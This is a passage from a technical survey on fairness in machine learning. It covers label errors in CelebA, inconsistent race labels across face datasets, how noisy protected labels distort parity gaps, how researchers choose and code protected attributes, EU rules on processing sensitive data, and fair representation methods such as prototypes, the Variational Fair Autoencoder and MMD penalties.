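In *A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022), Lingenfelter and co-authors estimated that at least a third of CelebA's images have one or more incorrect labels, and concluded that several attributes cannot be predicted reliably because they are labelled inconsistently. Each image has 40 labels, so the error rate per label could still be low. If errors were independent, a rate of just 1% per label would affect a third of the images. The effect on a fairness test depends on which labels are wrong and how often.

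*Identifying Incorrect Annotations in Multi-Label Classification Data* (2022) looked for label errors by training a classifier and flagging images whose labels contradicted its predictions. On five attributes, including Smiling and Eyeglasses, it estimated that 15% of images had an error, which would be around 30,000 in the full dataset. Of the 100 most suspicious images, 67 were mislabelled.

Wu and colleagues did a more detailed audit. They compared two annotators' labels, checked duplicates, and estimated error rates for the 12 attributes on which the annotators had agreed at least 95% of the time. For each of these attributes, two people labelled at least 500 images that CelebA marks as true and at least 500 that it marks as false. They discussed any disagreement until they reached a consensus, which served as the correct label.

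| Attribute | Disagreements between two annotators (of 1,000 images) | Contradictory duplicates (of 5,068 pairs) | Errors among "true" labels | Errors among "false" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 23 | 12 | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| Eyeglasses | 3 | 10 | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| Gray Hair | 37 | 49 | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Mouth Slightly Open | 17 | 178 | 1.6% | 20.9% |
| Blond Hair | 101 | 112 | – | – |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 | – | – |
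| Young | 169 | 190 | – | – |
| Black Hair | 232 | 270 | – | – |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 | – | – |
| High Cheekbones | 512 | 343 | – | – |

The dashes mark attributes that fell short of 95% agreement, so Wu and colleagues did not estimate error rates for them. These include Smiling, Young and Attractive, three of the most common labels in fairness tests, and High Cheekbones, one of *FineFACE*'s 13 targets. On High Cheekbones, the two annotators agreed no more often than if they had guessed at random.

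CelebA's Male label is much more reliable. Wu and colleagues' figures suggest that it is wrong for only about 2% of images, although *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) describes CelebA's gender and age labels as often wrong. *Fairness is in the details* (2025), an audit of who appears in face datasets, supports the 2% estimate. A classifier trained on FairFace agreed with CelebA's gender labels 97.2% of the time, even though it sometimes picked out a face in the background instead of the main subject.

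Errors in a target label can be large enough to change which model looks best. Wu and colleagues corrected the Mouth Slightly Open labels using a mixture of manual labelling and classifiers, which raised the share of images marked "true" from 48% to 63%. They trained four networks. Those trained on the original labels were about 94% accurate on the original labels but only 85% to 86% accurate on the corrected ones. Networks trained and tested on corrected labels reached about 95%. Some of the first group's apparent accuracy therefore came from reproducing labelling errors. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) found a similar benefit from training on the corrected labels. It also found that the original errors are not random, because they correlate with Smiling, Blurry and High Cheekbones.

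### Race labels differ between datasets

A label can also be consistent within one dataset and mean something different in another. Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested this for race using FairFace and three other datasets, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW. They reduced each one to the same four categories: Black, White, Asian and South Asian. They then trained a classifier on each dataset, treating it as an approximation of that dataset's rules for assigning race, and measured its accuracy on all four:

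| Trained on | Tested on BFW | Tested on FairFace | Tested on LAOFIW | Tested on RFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 64.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% |
| FairFace | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 87.0% |
| LAOFIW | 83.0% | 64.4% | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| RFW | 89.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 93.0% |

Agreement between the classifiers also varied by race. Khan and Fu measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Averaged over the datasets, kappa was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. The lowest single value was 0.44, for White faces in FairFace. If UTKFace follows the same pattern, *AIM-Fair*'s division into White and not White depends on the least consistent of the four categories.

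High agreement does not necessarily mean that a category is well defined. Khan and Fu collected 27 to 49 pictures of people from each of eight ethnic groups. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly on Koreans (0.96) and strongly on Gambians (0.89), but much less on Filipinos (0.47) and Ethiopians (0.58). Khan and Fu suspect that the datasets contain a narrow, stereotyped selection of Black and Asian faces, which makes those categories look more consistent than they are.

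Khan and Fu also tested whether the classifiers disagreed because the datasets use different labeling rules or because each classifier had seen different faces. They split each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Except for LAOFIW, classifiers from the same dataset agreed with one another more than classifiers from different datasets did, despite having a third of the training data. Khan and Fu conclude that the rules differ. This is plausible, but the evidence isn't decisive, because the three parts of a dataset also share a source of pictures, so their classifiers could make the same mistakes on unfamiliar faces.

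Newer datasets vary widely in how much effort goes into labelling. For *Face4FairShifts* (2025), 66 paid annotators received training and a team of five checked random samples of their work. For *WIDER-FAIR* (2026), a single person assigned every sex and ethnicity label based on appearance. This avoids disagreement between annotators, but it also means there was no second opinion to compare the labels with.

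### What wrong labels do to the parity gap

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and a model predicts "smiling" for 40% of the men and 60% of the women. The true parity gap is 20 percentage points. Now suppose 5% of the protected labels are wrong at random, so 50 men are labeled "woman" and 50 women are labeled "man".

The group labelled "woman" now contains 950 women and 50 men. The model predicts "smiling" for 570 of the women and 20 of the men, which is 59% of the group. The group labelled "man" contains 950 men and 50 women. The model predicts "smiling" for 380 of the men and 30 of the women, which is 41% of the group. The measured gap is 18 percentage points instead of 20.

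In general, let e₁ be the share of people labelled S = 1 who really belong to the other group, and e₀ the same share among people labelled S = 0. If the errors are unrelated to the model's predictions within each true group, then

measured gap = (1 − e₁ − e₀) × true gap

In the example, both shares are 5%, so the measured gap is 90% of the true one. For Male in CelebA, Wu and colleagues' error rates give a factor of 0.956, which would reduce a 20-point gap to about 19 points.

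Random label errors distort the measured gap between two groups more when one group is small. If a dataset had 200 people from a minority and 1,800 from a majority, a 5% error rate would move 10 people out of the minority and 90 into it. Almost a third of the people labeled as minority would then belong to the majority, and a true gap of 20 points between the groups would be measured as 13.5 points.

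The same factor applies to probes, because 2 × BA − 1, where BA is balanced accuracy, is the parity gap of the probe's guesses. With groups of equal size and 5% of labels wrong at random, a probe whose true balanced accuracy is 0.65 would score 0.635, so a producer would underestimate how much group information the representation leaks. But random errors cannot create a gap where none exists, and anyone who knows the error rates can correct for them. An encoder that made Z fully independent of the noisy labels would also make it independent of the true groups.

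This result does not hold when labelling errors depend on how a person looks. Suppose the model predicts "smiling" for exactly half of the 1,000 men and half of the 1,000 women, so the true gap is zero. Annotators label 50 of the men predicted to be smiling as women. The group labelled "man" then has 450 positive predictions among 950 people (47.4%), and the group labelled "woman" has 550 among 1,050 (52.4%). Errors in 2.5% of the labels have created a gap of five points. If the true gap had been five points in favour of men, similar errors could have hidden it.

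Errors in the target label can also make an accurate model look unfair when they affect one group more than another. Suppose that half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women are smiling, and annotators miss one in ten of the men's smiles but none of the women's. A perfect model predicts "smiling" for 500 people in each group, but 50 of its predictions for men count as false positives, out of 550 men labelled "not smiling". Its false positive rate is therefore 9.1% for men and zero for women, which gives an equalized odds gap of 0.091. A model that copied the annotators' mistakes would score better on equalized odds, with a gap of zero, although it would predict "smiling" for 45% of men and 50% of women.

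A larger test set drawn from the same labels would contain the same bias. To find such errors, researchers need to relabel a sample within each group and compare the error rates. Wu and colleagues' audit reports errors separately for "true" and "false" labels, but it does not compare error rates for men and women on targets such as Gray Hair or Mouth Slightly Open.

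## Which protected attributes are chosen, and how they are used

Most of these datasets contain several possible protected attributes. Adult has columns for sex, race, age and household relationship, and each is used as the protected attribute S in some papers and as an ordinary input in others. Researchers also have to decide how to divide people into groups and when a method may use S.

### Choices in published work

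Zemel and colleagues used sex as the protected attribute on Adult and age on German Credit. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) reused their datasets and their training and test splits, but named age as the protected attribute on Adult and gender on German Credit. It also described Adult's target label as whether an account holder has over $50,000 in an account, when the label actually concerns annual income. The paper exactly swaps Zemel and colleagues' two attributes, so a writing error seems more likely than a deliberate change, but readers still can't tell which attribute its results on Adult concern.

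Later papers vary more widely. Some protect one attribute at a time, as *Fairness-Aware Learning with Prejudice Free Representations* (2020) does with race and sex. Others protect combinations, such as the pairs of gender and race in *SoFaiR* (2022). *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) keeps age as a number instead of dividing it at a cut-off. One concern in that paper is that a model that predicts high incomes too readily for older people could exclude them from support for low-income households.

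*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses marital status as the protected attribute on ACSIncome. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) protects gender instead and uses marital status as one of only four inputs to its income model. The most unusual protected attribute is CelebA's Chubby label, which *MIFair* (Monnier, George and colleagues, 2026) combines with Male.

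| Dataset | Work | Protected attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Zemel and colleagues | Sex |
| Adult | Louizos and colleagues | Age, according to the paper |
| Adult | *Fairness-Aware Learning with Prejudice Free Representations* | Race; sex |
| Adult | *SoFaiR* | Sex; sex and race combined |
| Adult | *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* | Age, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 |
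| Adult | *Shapley meets Rawls* | Sex |
| Adult | Monnier and colleagues | Sex, race and relationship combined (8 groups) |
| KDD Census-Income | Le Quy and colleagues | Sex; race (White or non-White) |
| ACSIncome | Luo and colleagues | Marital status (5 classes) |
| German Credit | Zemel and colleagues | Age |
| German Credit | Louizos and colleagues | Sex, according to the paper |
| Heritage Health | Zemel and colleagues | Age (over 65 or not) |
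| Heritage Health | *SoFaiR* | Sex and age combined (18 groups) |
| COMPAS | Shkabrii and colleagues | Sex and age combined (4 groups) |
| UTKFace | Shkabrii and colleagues | Race (White, Black or Other) |
| CelebA | Shkabrii and colleagues | Male |
| CelebA | Majumdar and colleagues | Male; Young |
| CelebA | Monnier and colleagues | Male and Chubby combined (4 groups) |

Scores from two papers that both use Adult may not be comparable if the papers protect different attributes. Base rates in Adult differ more between men and women than between Black people and everyone else, so a method that protects race starts from a smaller gap. The relationship column also makes sex easier to recover than race. On Heritage Health, the prediction target varies too. Zemel and colleagues predict whether each of 147,473 patients will spend time in hospital, while *SoFaiR* predicts whether each of about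 95,000 patients has a Charlson index above zero.

Researchers ignore many attributes that the law protects. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compared 36 tabular datasets with a list of protected attributes it compiled from six international human rights documents and from American and European rules on lending and hiring. No dataset recorded religion, belief or opinion. Three recorded disability or health conditions, but no experiment used them as protected attributes. Wealth and poverty were more often available but rarely protected, partly because income is so often the prediction target. Researchers also sometimes protected attributes that are not on the legal list, such as body mass index and profession in tabular data and Chubby in face data.

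### Turning a column into groups

Many methods expect S to be 0 or 1. To get there from a column with many values, researchers make up to five decisions:

1. They choose a column.
2. They drop some records, because the value is missing or the group is small.
3. They merge categories, for example into White and non-White.
4. If the attribute is a number, they choose a cut-off.
5. They decide whether S and columns close to it stay in X.

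Monnier and colleagues protect relationship status on the Adult dataset but keep marital status as an input, although the two columns overlap heavily.

Merging categories can hide a gap. When S has more than two values, Luo and colleagues define the parity gap as the largest difference in positive prediction rates between any two groups. Suppose a model approves 25% of White applicants, 10% of 750 Black applicants and 30% of 250 Asian applicants. The largest gap is 20 percentage points, between Asian and Black applicants. A merged non-White group has 150 approvals among 1,000 people, or 15%, so the measured gap falls to 10 points. The rate of a merged group is an average of the rates of its parts, so merging groups, like dropping one, can reduce this gap but never increase it.

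Age cut-offs have a less predictable effect. Suppose a model approves 10% of 200 people under 25, 35% of 600 people aged 25 to 59, and 15% of 200 people aged 60 or over.

| Coding of age | Approval rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25, or 25 and over | 10% and 30% | 20 points |
| Under 60, or 60 and over | 28.75% and 15% | 13.75 points |
| 25 to 59, or any other age | 35% and 12.5% | 22.5 points |
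| All three groups | 10%, 35% and 15% | 25 points |

Keeping age as a number avoids the cut-off but requires a method and a fairness measure that can handle a continuous S.

### What researchers do with small groups

To find out how common such decisions are, Simson and colleagues examined 142 publications on fair classification. Many used several datasets, giving 280 publication-dataset pairs. For each pair, they searched the paper, its appendices and its code for the target, the inputs and the protected attributes.

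Their most detailed example is race in COMPAS, which has six categories: African-American, Asian, Caucasian, Hispanic, Native American and Other. Of 69 publications that used the dataset, 59 gave enough information to reconstruct how they handled race. Of these, 38 dropped some groups, 20 merged groups and only one left the categories unchanged. The most common approach was to keep only African-American and Caucasian defendants. Of the 59 publications, 53 used two groups, and none of the 58 that altered the categories kept Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

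Dropping a group simplifies the experiment, but a deployed system will still be used on people from that group. An encoder trained without data on Asian defendants can still be given their records later, and a small gap between Black and White defendants gives no information about how the encoder will treat Asian defendants.

Documentation was often poor. Of 262 experiments with a prediction task, 23 did not give enough information to identify the protected attribute. In half, the input columns were unclear or had to be guessed. Source code was available for 108 of the 280 pairs. Some documented choices were also wrong. Of the 22 publications that used German Credit, 10 reported extracting sex from it, which is impossible.

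Simson and colleagues then tested whether these decisions change which model looks fairest. They used the Bank Marketing dataset, where the task is to predict whether a customer of a Portuguese bank will open a term deposit after a phone call. Nine publications had used seven combinations of dataset version, protected attribute and coding. Some treated age as the protected attribute, others job or marital status, and there were three ways of dividing age into two groups. For each combination, Simson and colleagues trained 13 models on ten splits of the data and ranked the models by performance and by equalized odds.

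The performance rankings were similar across the seven combinations, with an average correlation of 0.75 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship), but the average for the fairness rankings was 0.04. In one run, the second-fairest model under one combination was the second least fair under another. Some disagreement is natural, because a model can be fair by age and unfair by marital status. But knowing only that a paper tested fairness on Bank Marketing gives readers almost no help in choosing a fair model.

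The publications date from 2021 or earlier. Simson and colleagues also checked papers from 2023 and found much the same practices, except that folktables had become popular.

### Where S enters a method

Two methods can protect the same attribute but need it at different times. This matters in deployment because the attribute may be available for a research dataset but not for a new loan applicant.

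| Where the method uses S | Example | Who must have S |
|---|---|---|
| As an input to the encoder | Louizos and colleagues, Luo and colleagues | The data producer, for every person it encodes |
| In training only | Shkabrii and colleagues | The data producer, for the training records |
| To adjust predictions | Hardt and colleagues | Whoever makes the decision, for every decision |
| In evaluation only | Majumdar and colleagues | Whoever tests the model, for the test records |

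An encoder that receives S can treat the same value differently in different groups. Zemel and colleagues' method learns separate column weights for each of the two groups. They illustrate the benefit with an example in which high grades in economics predict success at university in one community and excellence in sports predicts it in another. In their experiment on Adult, the column whose weight differed most between men and women was "never married". With separate weights, a man and a woman whose records are otherwise identical can receive different representations. The producer must also ask every new applicant for S, using the same categories as in training, and needs a plan for people who do not answer.

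A method that uses S only in training avoids this problem. Shkabrii and colleagues' FAIRSPLIT penalises statistical dependence between S and the part of the representation used for prediction. After training, the encoder needs only X. FAIRSPLIT still needs reasonably good training labels for S. On CelebA, with Attractive as the target and Male as the protected attribute, it reduced the parity gap from 52.8 points under ordinary training to 18.3. The gap was 28.0 points when 30% of the labels for S were missing, and the improvement disappeared when 30% were wrong. Producers may therefore do better to leave uncertain labels blank than to guess them.

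Adjusting a trained model's predictions separately for each group requires the protected attribute S at decision time. Cerrato and colleagues note that this is provably optimal where using S at that stage is acceptable. It does not suit a producer that shares only the representation Z, because the consumer would also need S.

### Training without S

Some methods do not use S in training at all, usually because the law or privacy concerns make it unavailable. Majumdar and colleagues' version for face images relies on other labels that may be related to S:

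1. It trains an ordinary model for the target, such as Wearing Necktie.
2. It measures how much the model's accuracy differs between images with and without each of the other labels, leaving out the protected ones.
3. It selects the label with the largest difference. A second label can be added if a statistical test finds it independent of the first.
4. It combines the target with the selected labels, which gives four classes for one label and eight for two.
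5. It trains the network to keep these classes apart, then adds a classifier for the target.

Majumdar and colleagues used Male and Young only to evaluate the results. They compared their method with ordinary training and with a version that had access to the protected attribute. The table gives the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points.

| Target | Ordinary training | One other label | Two other labels | Protected attribute known |
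|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Nose (LFWA) | 2.73 | 1.07 | 1.99 | 0.74 |
| Black Hair (LFWA) | 5.37 | 3.43 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| 5 o'clock Shadow (LFWA) | 27.08 | 23.11 | 22.87 | 22.82 |
| Wearing Necktie (CelebA) | 17.96 | 9.19 | 8.40 | 8.61 |
| Sideburns (CelebA) | 11.98 | 6.16 | 6.84 | 5.99 |
| Gray Hair (CelebA) | 5.92 | 3.35 | 3.60 | 3.26 |

Majumdar and colleagues' method performed nearly as well as the version that was given S, and twice did slightly better. It also outperformed Adversarially Reweighted Learning, an earlier method that concentrates on regions of the data where the model makes many errors. Averaged over the LFWA labels, its accuracy differed by 7.35 points between men and women, compared with 9.41 for the earlier method, and its overall accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 80.3%.

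However, the ordinary model was a weak baseline. When trained to detect Bangs on LFWA, it predicted "no" for every image. On the three CelebA targets, which are all rare, its accuracy for every group was identical to that of another comparison method, Learning from Failure, so it may have done the same there. Part of the improvement could therefore come from learning to recognise neckties at all, which would help men most because they wear neckties more often.

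The method also sometimes selected a close substitute for S. For Sideburns, the selected label had a correlation of 0.79 with gender, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Gray Hair, the correlation was only 0.11 and the difference in accuracy still fell, so a strong proxy isn't always necessary. None of these results shows that gender can't be recovered from the representation. Training a network to separate images by a label closely related to gender could even make gender easier to recover. A producer who wants invariance would have to test for it with probes, which requires S.

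### Combinations of attributes

Parity for sex and parity for race do not guarantee parity for combinations of the two. In this invented example, a model judges 400 people:

| Group | People | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 100 | 50 |
| White women | 100 | 10 |
| Black men | 100 | 10 |
| Black women | 100 | 50 |

The model approves 60 of 200 men and 60 of 200 women, so the parity gap for sex is zero. It also approves 60 of 200 White people and 60 of 200 Black people, so the gap for race is zero. Yet it approves 50% of White men and Black women but only 10% of White women and Black men, a gap of 40 points.

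Probes that predict sex and race separately can miss the same problem. If Z consisted only of this decision, no probe could predict either attribute with a balanced accuracy above 0.5. But a probe for the four combined groups could predict "White man" for everyone approved and "White woman" for everyone else. It would be right for 50% of White men, 90% of White women and nobody else, which averages 35%, compared with 25% by chance. Making Z independent of sex and race together is the stronger requirement, because it also makes Z independent of each one alone.

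Monnier and colleagues address combinations of protected attributes by penalizing a classifier during training for the mutual information between its predictions and the full set of attributes. They estimate this by counting the groups in each training batch. On Adult, they divide sex, race and relationship into two values each, giving eight groups. With a strong enough penalty, no two groups' positive prediction rates differed by more than 20 points. They describe this limit as commonly accepted, but it is lenient, since the base rates of men and women in Adult differ by slightly less than 20 points.

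They also compared their method with an earlier one, using that method's code to prepare the data. This produced 20 groups from sex and race, although Adult's two sexes and five race categories should give only ten. They measured unfairness by summing, over all groups, the difference between the group's positive prediction rate and the overall rate. Without a penalty, unfairness was 1.10 and accuracy was 84.6%. At the strongest setting they report, their method reduced unfairness to 0.19 and accuracy to 78.8%. The earlier method reduced unfairness to 0.08, but its accuracy was 60.2%, far below the 76% from predicting a low income for everyone.

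Because the penalty acts on predictions, it protects people only if whoever makes the predictions chooses to use it. Shkabrii and colleagues apply their penalty to the representation instead. On COMPAS, with four groups formed from sex and age, they reduced the largest parity gap from 35.2 to 16.8 points. This lowered average precision, a measure of how well the model ranks people, by 2.3 points.

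Small groups limit all such work. CelebA has hundreds of times as many women without the Chubby label as with it. On Adult, Monnier and colleagues' results were weakest for equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates and so uses only people with high incomes. Non-White groups had too few high earners for reliable estimates. If a group has 50 people and a true approval rate of 10%, chance can easily move the measured rate by four points in either direction. The largest gap among many small groups will therefore look large even for a fair model. Simson and colleagues recommend reporting this uncertainty instead of dropping or merging the groups.

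### Are the labels identities?

Critics have challenged the categories used, especially in face datasets. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes argued that research on automatic gender recognition treats gender as binary, unchanging and visible in the body, and so excludes many transgender people. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and co-authors tested commercial gender classifiers in 2019 and found that they performed worse on transgender people than on others. The classifiers offered only "male" and "female", so they could not classify non-binary people correctly.

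Alex Hanna and co-authors made a related argument about race in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). They object to treating race as a fixed property of a person, like height, because institutions and social relations create racial categories. The race a person identifies with can differ from the race others see and from the race on an official form. Simson and colleagues give the example of people from the Middle East and North Africa, whom the US government classifies as White. Annotators for FairFace could label the same people Middle Eastern.

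Discrimination often depends on how others perceive a person. A landlord who turns someone away at the door acts on what he sees, so a label based on appearance may describe the cause of the harm better than the person's own identity does. This is a good reason to keep such labels for studying decisions that people make from photographs or in person. The labels suit this purpose only if annotators perceive people roughly as the people making those decisions do, and Khan and Fu's results suggest that perceptions of race vary. The labels are also less relevant to harms that do not depend on appearance, such as those that follow from family wealth or legal status.

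The reply does not justify describing the labels as identities. A low gap on CelebA's Male label is evidence about how a model treats people whom annotators perceived as men and women. The dataset does not identify transgender or non-binary people, so a low gap is not evidence that the model treats them fairly.

### The European rule on using sensitive data

Hiding race from a model requires data on race. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin, religion and health, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so the restriction is a bigger obstacle to work on race than to most experiments on Adult.

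Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an exception that allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It also had to control access to the data, keep it from other parties, record why it needed the data, and delete it after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever came first.

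In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and to organisations that deploy AI, and replacing "strictly necessary" with "necessary". Parliament approved amendments to the Act in June 2026, which the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes as simplification measures that maintain the law's main provisions. The Council then gave its final approval, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The final wording may differ from the Commission's proposal, so a provider needs to check the amended Act for who may use the exception and how strict the necessity test is.

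The original conditions are easier to meet with some methods than with others. A producer that uses race only in training can delete it afterwards and never needs to send it to a consumer. An encoder that takes race as an input needs it for every new applicant, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete the data. Adjusting predictions by race has the same problem, and if the consumer makes the adjustment, the producer may also have to share data that the exception required it to withhold.

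## Methods that match the representations of different groups

If Z has the same distribution among men and women, no classifier can infer sex from it. One family of methods therefore adds a penalty to training that grows as the two distributions move apart. The methods differ mainly in how they measure the distance between the distributions, and several of their measures can be close to zero while a classifier can still infer S from Z.

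### The prototype method

Zemel and colleagues describe each person by similarity to a small set of prototypes. A prototype is an invented record with the same columns as X. For a record x and K prototypes v₁ to v_K, the encoder computes

P(Z = k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(x, vⱼ))

Here d(x, v) is the sum of the squared differences between the two records, with a learned weight for each column. The K probabilities add up to one and are largest for the closest prototypes. This is a soft assignment because each person belongs partly to every prototype.

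Training adjusts the prototypes, the column weights and one number w_k between 0 and 1 for each prototype, so as to minimise

L = A_z × L_z + A_x × L_x + A_y × L_y

- L_z measures unfairness. For each prototype, it takes the difference between the average probability among men and among women, ignoring the sign, and then adds up these differences.
- L_x measures lost information. It is the squared error from rebuilding each record as a weighted average of the prototypes.
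- L_y measures how badly the model predicts Y. The prediction is Σ P(Z = k | x) × w_k, a weighted average of the prototypes' numbers.

Zemel and colleagues set A_x to 0.01 and tried values from 0.1 to 10 for the other two weights, and also tried zero for A_z. They minimised L with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that chooses each step from the slope of the loss and an estimate of its curvature. They then used validation data to pick the weights with either the lowest discrimination (their term for the parity gap) or the largest difference between accuracy and discrimination.

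On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, each prototype's average probability differed between men and women by at most 0.0027. Zemel and colleagues concluded that the representation Z contains very little information about the protected attribute S.

They also tested the representation on a task it was not built for. They removed age from X, trained the encoder with income as the target, then trained a linear model to predict age from each person's vector of K probabilities. Its accuracy was less than 7% lower than that of a linear model trained on the original records, and its discrimination was more than 97% lower.

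### Why matching averages is not enough

In the transfer experiment, the linear model received each person's whole vector of prototype probabilities. Two groups can have the same average vector but different distributions of vectors, so the figure of 0.0027 is not strong evidence here. It would be if the data consumer received only one prototype per person, drawn at random with that person's probabilities. The parity gap of any classifier would then be at most half the sum of the differences, or 1.35 percentage points with ten prototypes.

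An invented example with two prototypes shows how much this matters:

| People | Number | Probability of prototype 1 | Probability of prototype 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Women, first half | 50 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Women, second half | 50 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The average vector is (0.5, 0.5) for both groups, so L_z is zero. But only men have two equal probabilities, so anyone who sees the vectors can identify every man. A consumer could then approve all the men and none of the women.

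The encoder can produce vectors like these because it learns separate column weights for men and women. If all the men's weights were close to zero, every man would be equally close to both prototypes. The other two terms of the loss discourage such an extreme solution, but L_z does not.

Zemel and colleagues checked whether they could predict S from the vectors, and their accuracy was close to chance. However, their predictor was also a weighted average, Σ P(Z = k | x) × u_k, and they scored it by how close its output was to the true value of S. When the average vectors match, the average output is the same for men and women, whatever u_k is. If the output stays between 0 and 1, the score averaged over the two groups is then exactly 0.5, so this test could not have detected the leak in the example.

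The 97% reduction in discrimination has a similar weakness. Zemel and colleagues' formula for discrimination averages the model's predictions, which they define as probabilities. By this measure, any linear model has almost no discrimination once the average vectors match. But a consumer usually has to turn probabilities into decisions. In the example, approving everyone whose first probability is above 0.7 accepts half of the women and no men.

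Louizos and colleagues pointed out this gap in 2015. They also found that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, could recover S from the prototype representation of Adult.

### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

Louizos and colleagues' own method, the Variational Fair Autoencoder, does not use prototypes. An autoencoder consists of an encoder that compresses a record into Z and a decoder that rebuilds the record from Z. In the variational kind, the encoder outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution for each person, and Z is a random draw from that distribution. In its simplest form, training maximises

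E[log p(x | z, s)] − KL(q(z | x, s) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second penalises the encoder according to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a person's distribution, q(z | x, s), is from a fixed standard normal distribution, p(z). Storing information in Z therefore increases this penalty.

The decoder receives the person's sex, S, as well as Z, so storing sex in Z would increase the loss without improving the rebuilt record. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) explains that ideal networks with optimal training would make Z and S independent, but real networks only approximate this.

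When Y and S are correlated, an encoder that removes everything related to S may also remove most of what predicts Y. Louizos and colleagues therefore train a classifier for Y on Z at the same time, but this can lead the encoder to put information about S back into Z. On Adult, for example, a representation that identified high earners would also reveal something about sex, because men are more likely to have high incomes.

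### Maximum mean discrepancy

To counter this leak, Louizos and colleagues added a penalty called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a measure of similarity between two representations:

k(z, z′) = exp(−γ × ‖z − z′‖²)

The similarity is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 as they move apart. The number γ sets how quickly it falls. The penalty combines three averages:

MMD = average k between men + average k between women − 2 × average k between a man and a woman

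If both groups have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the penalty is zero. With unlimited data and this choice of k, the penalty is zero only if the distributions are identical, so it detects differences in spread and shape that L_z misses.

In the two-prototype example, the first probability can serve as Z, since the second adds no information. With γ = 10, the average similarity is 1 between men, 0.501 between women, and 0.202 between a man and a woman, so the MMD is 1.10. The MMD falls to 0.059 with γ = 1 and to 0.0007 with γ = 0.1, although everyone's sex can be determined from the representation in all three cases. A penalty with an unsuitable γ may therefore be too weak to affect training.

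Computing the similarity of every pair is slow, so Louizos and colleagues approximate the penalty with 500 random features and train on batches of 100 records. When S has more than two values, they compare each group with the whole population.

They tested the method on Adult, German Credit and Heritage Health, and presented the results as charts. They trained two probes, a logistic regression and a random forest, to look for remaining information about S.

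On Adult, the prototype method had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination, but the autoencoder removed more information about S. Adding the MMD penalty to the autoencoder reduced discrimination considerably. On German Credit, neither probe detected much information about S in any of the representations, although the prototype method still produced some discrimination. With only 1,000 records, a small amount of remaining information about S would be hard to detect.

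Accuracy on Heritage Health was uninformative because only 15% of patients went to hospital and every model seemed to predict that nobody would. Both probes recovered some information about age from the autoencoder without MMD, but only the random forest did so after Louizos and colleagues added the MMD penalty. Stronger probes later recovered much more information from the method's representation of Adult.

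### Limiting mutual information

Mutual information, I(Z; S), doesn't require choosing γ, but it is difficult to compute. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) explains that an upper bound is possible when one of the conditional distributions is known. A producer knows the distribution of Z for each record, because the encoder outputs it. But the distribution of Z for all women is a mixture over every woman's record, which is much harder to calculate. Researchers have therefore bounded I(Z; S) indirectly. They need an upper bound, because minimising a lower bound can leave I(Z; S) large.

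Song, Kalluri and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Controllable Fair Representations*, use the simplest upper bound. They limit C₁, the average KL divergence between each person's distribution and a fixed one. C₁ is at least as large as everything Z reveals about X and S together:

C₁ ≥ I(Z; X, S) = I(Z; S) + I(Z; X | S)

The last term is the information about a person that Z holds beyond S, which is what the producer wants to keep. A limit on C₁ low enough to guarantee fairness would therefore make Z almost useless. In one of Song and colleagues' experiments on Adult, the limit on C₁ was 10, which did not guarantee fairness because a person's sex contains less than one bit of information.

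A second limit, C₂, comes from an adversary trained to predict S. It satisfies I(Z; S) ≤ C₂ + ℓ, where ℓ measures how far the adversary falls short of the best possible predictor. Because ℓ is unknown in practice, C₂ is a reliable limit only if the adversary is close to the best possible predictor.

The main advance in Song and colleagues' work is that the user controls these quantities by setting limits on them. The algorithm raises a penalty's weight whenever training exceeds the corresponding limit. Zemel and colleagues and Louizos and colleagues instead choose a fixed weight for each penalty and have to find out by trial how much unfairness results. A single run of Song and colleagues' method for each setting gave more informative representations than a search over 25 combinations of fixed weights.

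Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, found a closer upper bound. If the encoder receives only X, then

I(Z; S) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | S)

In words, what Z reveals about S is everything it holds about the record minus what it holds beyond S. Moyer and colleagues bound the first part from above with a KL divergence. They bound the second part from below by testing how well a decoder can rebuild X from Z and S together. This gives

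I(Z; S) ≤ KL term + rebuilding error − H(X | S)

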